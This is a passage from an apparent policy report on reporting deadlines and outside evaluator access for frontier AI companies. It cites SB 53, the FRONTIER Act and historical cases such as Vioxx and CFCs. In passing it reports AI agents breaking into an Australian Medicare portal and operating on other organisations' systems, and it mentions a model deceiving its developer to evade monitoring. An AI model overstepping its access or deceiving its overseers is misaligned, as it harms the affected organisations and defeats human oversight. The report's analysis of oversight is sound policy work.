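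The deadlines would have made a difference if they had applied to OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. The security team had recorded it by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. California's rule probably did not apply, though, because it generally covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It can also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if it does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly, including any loss of control of a frontier model.

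Even with a wide definition of what must be reported, a company only has to report what it discovers. This gives careless companies an advantage, because the reporting deadline doesn't start running until they look for problems and find one. Hugging Face and the German wiki's moderator also needed to know whose agents were on their systems, and a confidential report to California would not have told them.

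Fast reporting also has risks. After 72 hours a company may still be investigating, and its first account may be wrong. A detailed report could show attackers a weakness that the company has not fixed. SB 53 therefore lets companies amend their reports and makes officials consider security before sharing them. Each exception protects legitimate secrets but also makes it easier for a company to hide an embarrassing failure.

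### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can look for dangers that company staff have missed or become used to. Alan Chan of the research group GovAI said of AI companies in September 2026 that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). He pointed out that companies often run unreleased models without important safeguards, so the safety tests they publish may not show how staff use the models.

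Access to company data would have helped most with Vioxx, because outsiders could not combine the results of the placebo trials until lawsuits forced their release. Scientists studying CFCs did not need access to company laboratories, because they could measure the gases in the air. AI models inside a company leave no such public trace unless they get out.

Evaluators need independence as well as access, and the US Bureau of Mines lacked independence when it tested leaded exhaust for GM. The FRONTIER Act would require large AI companies to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, although the company could pay for the audit. A separate system would license organisations to check the largest companies, and the government could withdraw a licence if an organisation lost its independence. Dyck and colleagues' fraud study found that auditors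 revealed a larger share of frauds after the accounting reforms of 2002. This is only limited encouragement, because few cases came from those years.

Giving outsiders the same access as employees would also mean more people could leak or lose a company's most valuable secrets. A thief who could not get into OpenAI might try an evaluator with weaker security. OpenAI therefore has a legitimate reason to limit what its staff share, but it needs to tell them the limits in advance.

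Even with access, evaluators may not understand what they see. Chan said that the AI tools investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable". Investigators needed these tools because the agents had produced far too much material to read by hand in the few days METR and Redwood Research spent in OpenAI's offices. Evaluators that do find a danger take a risk by reporting it, because SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation, even when they help a government investigation.
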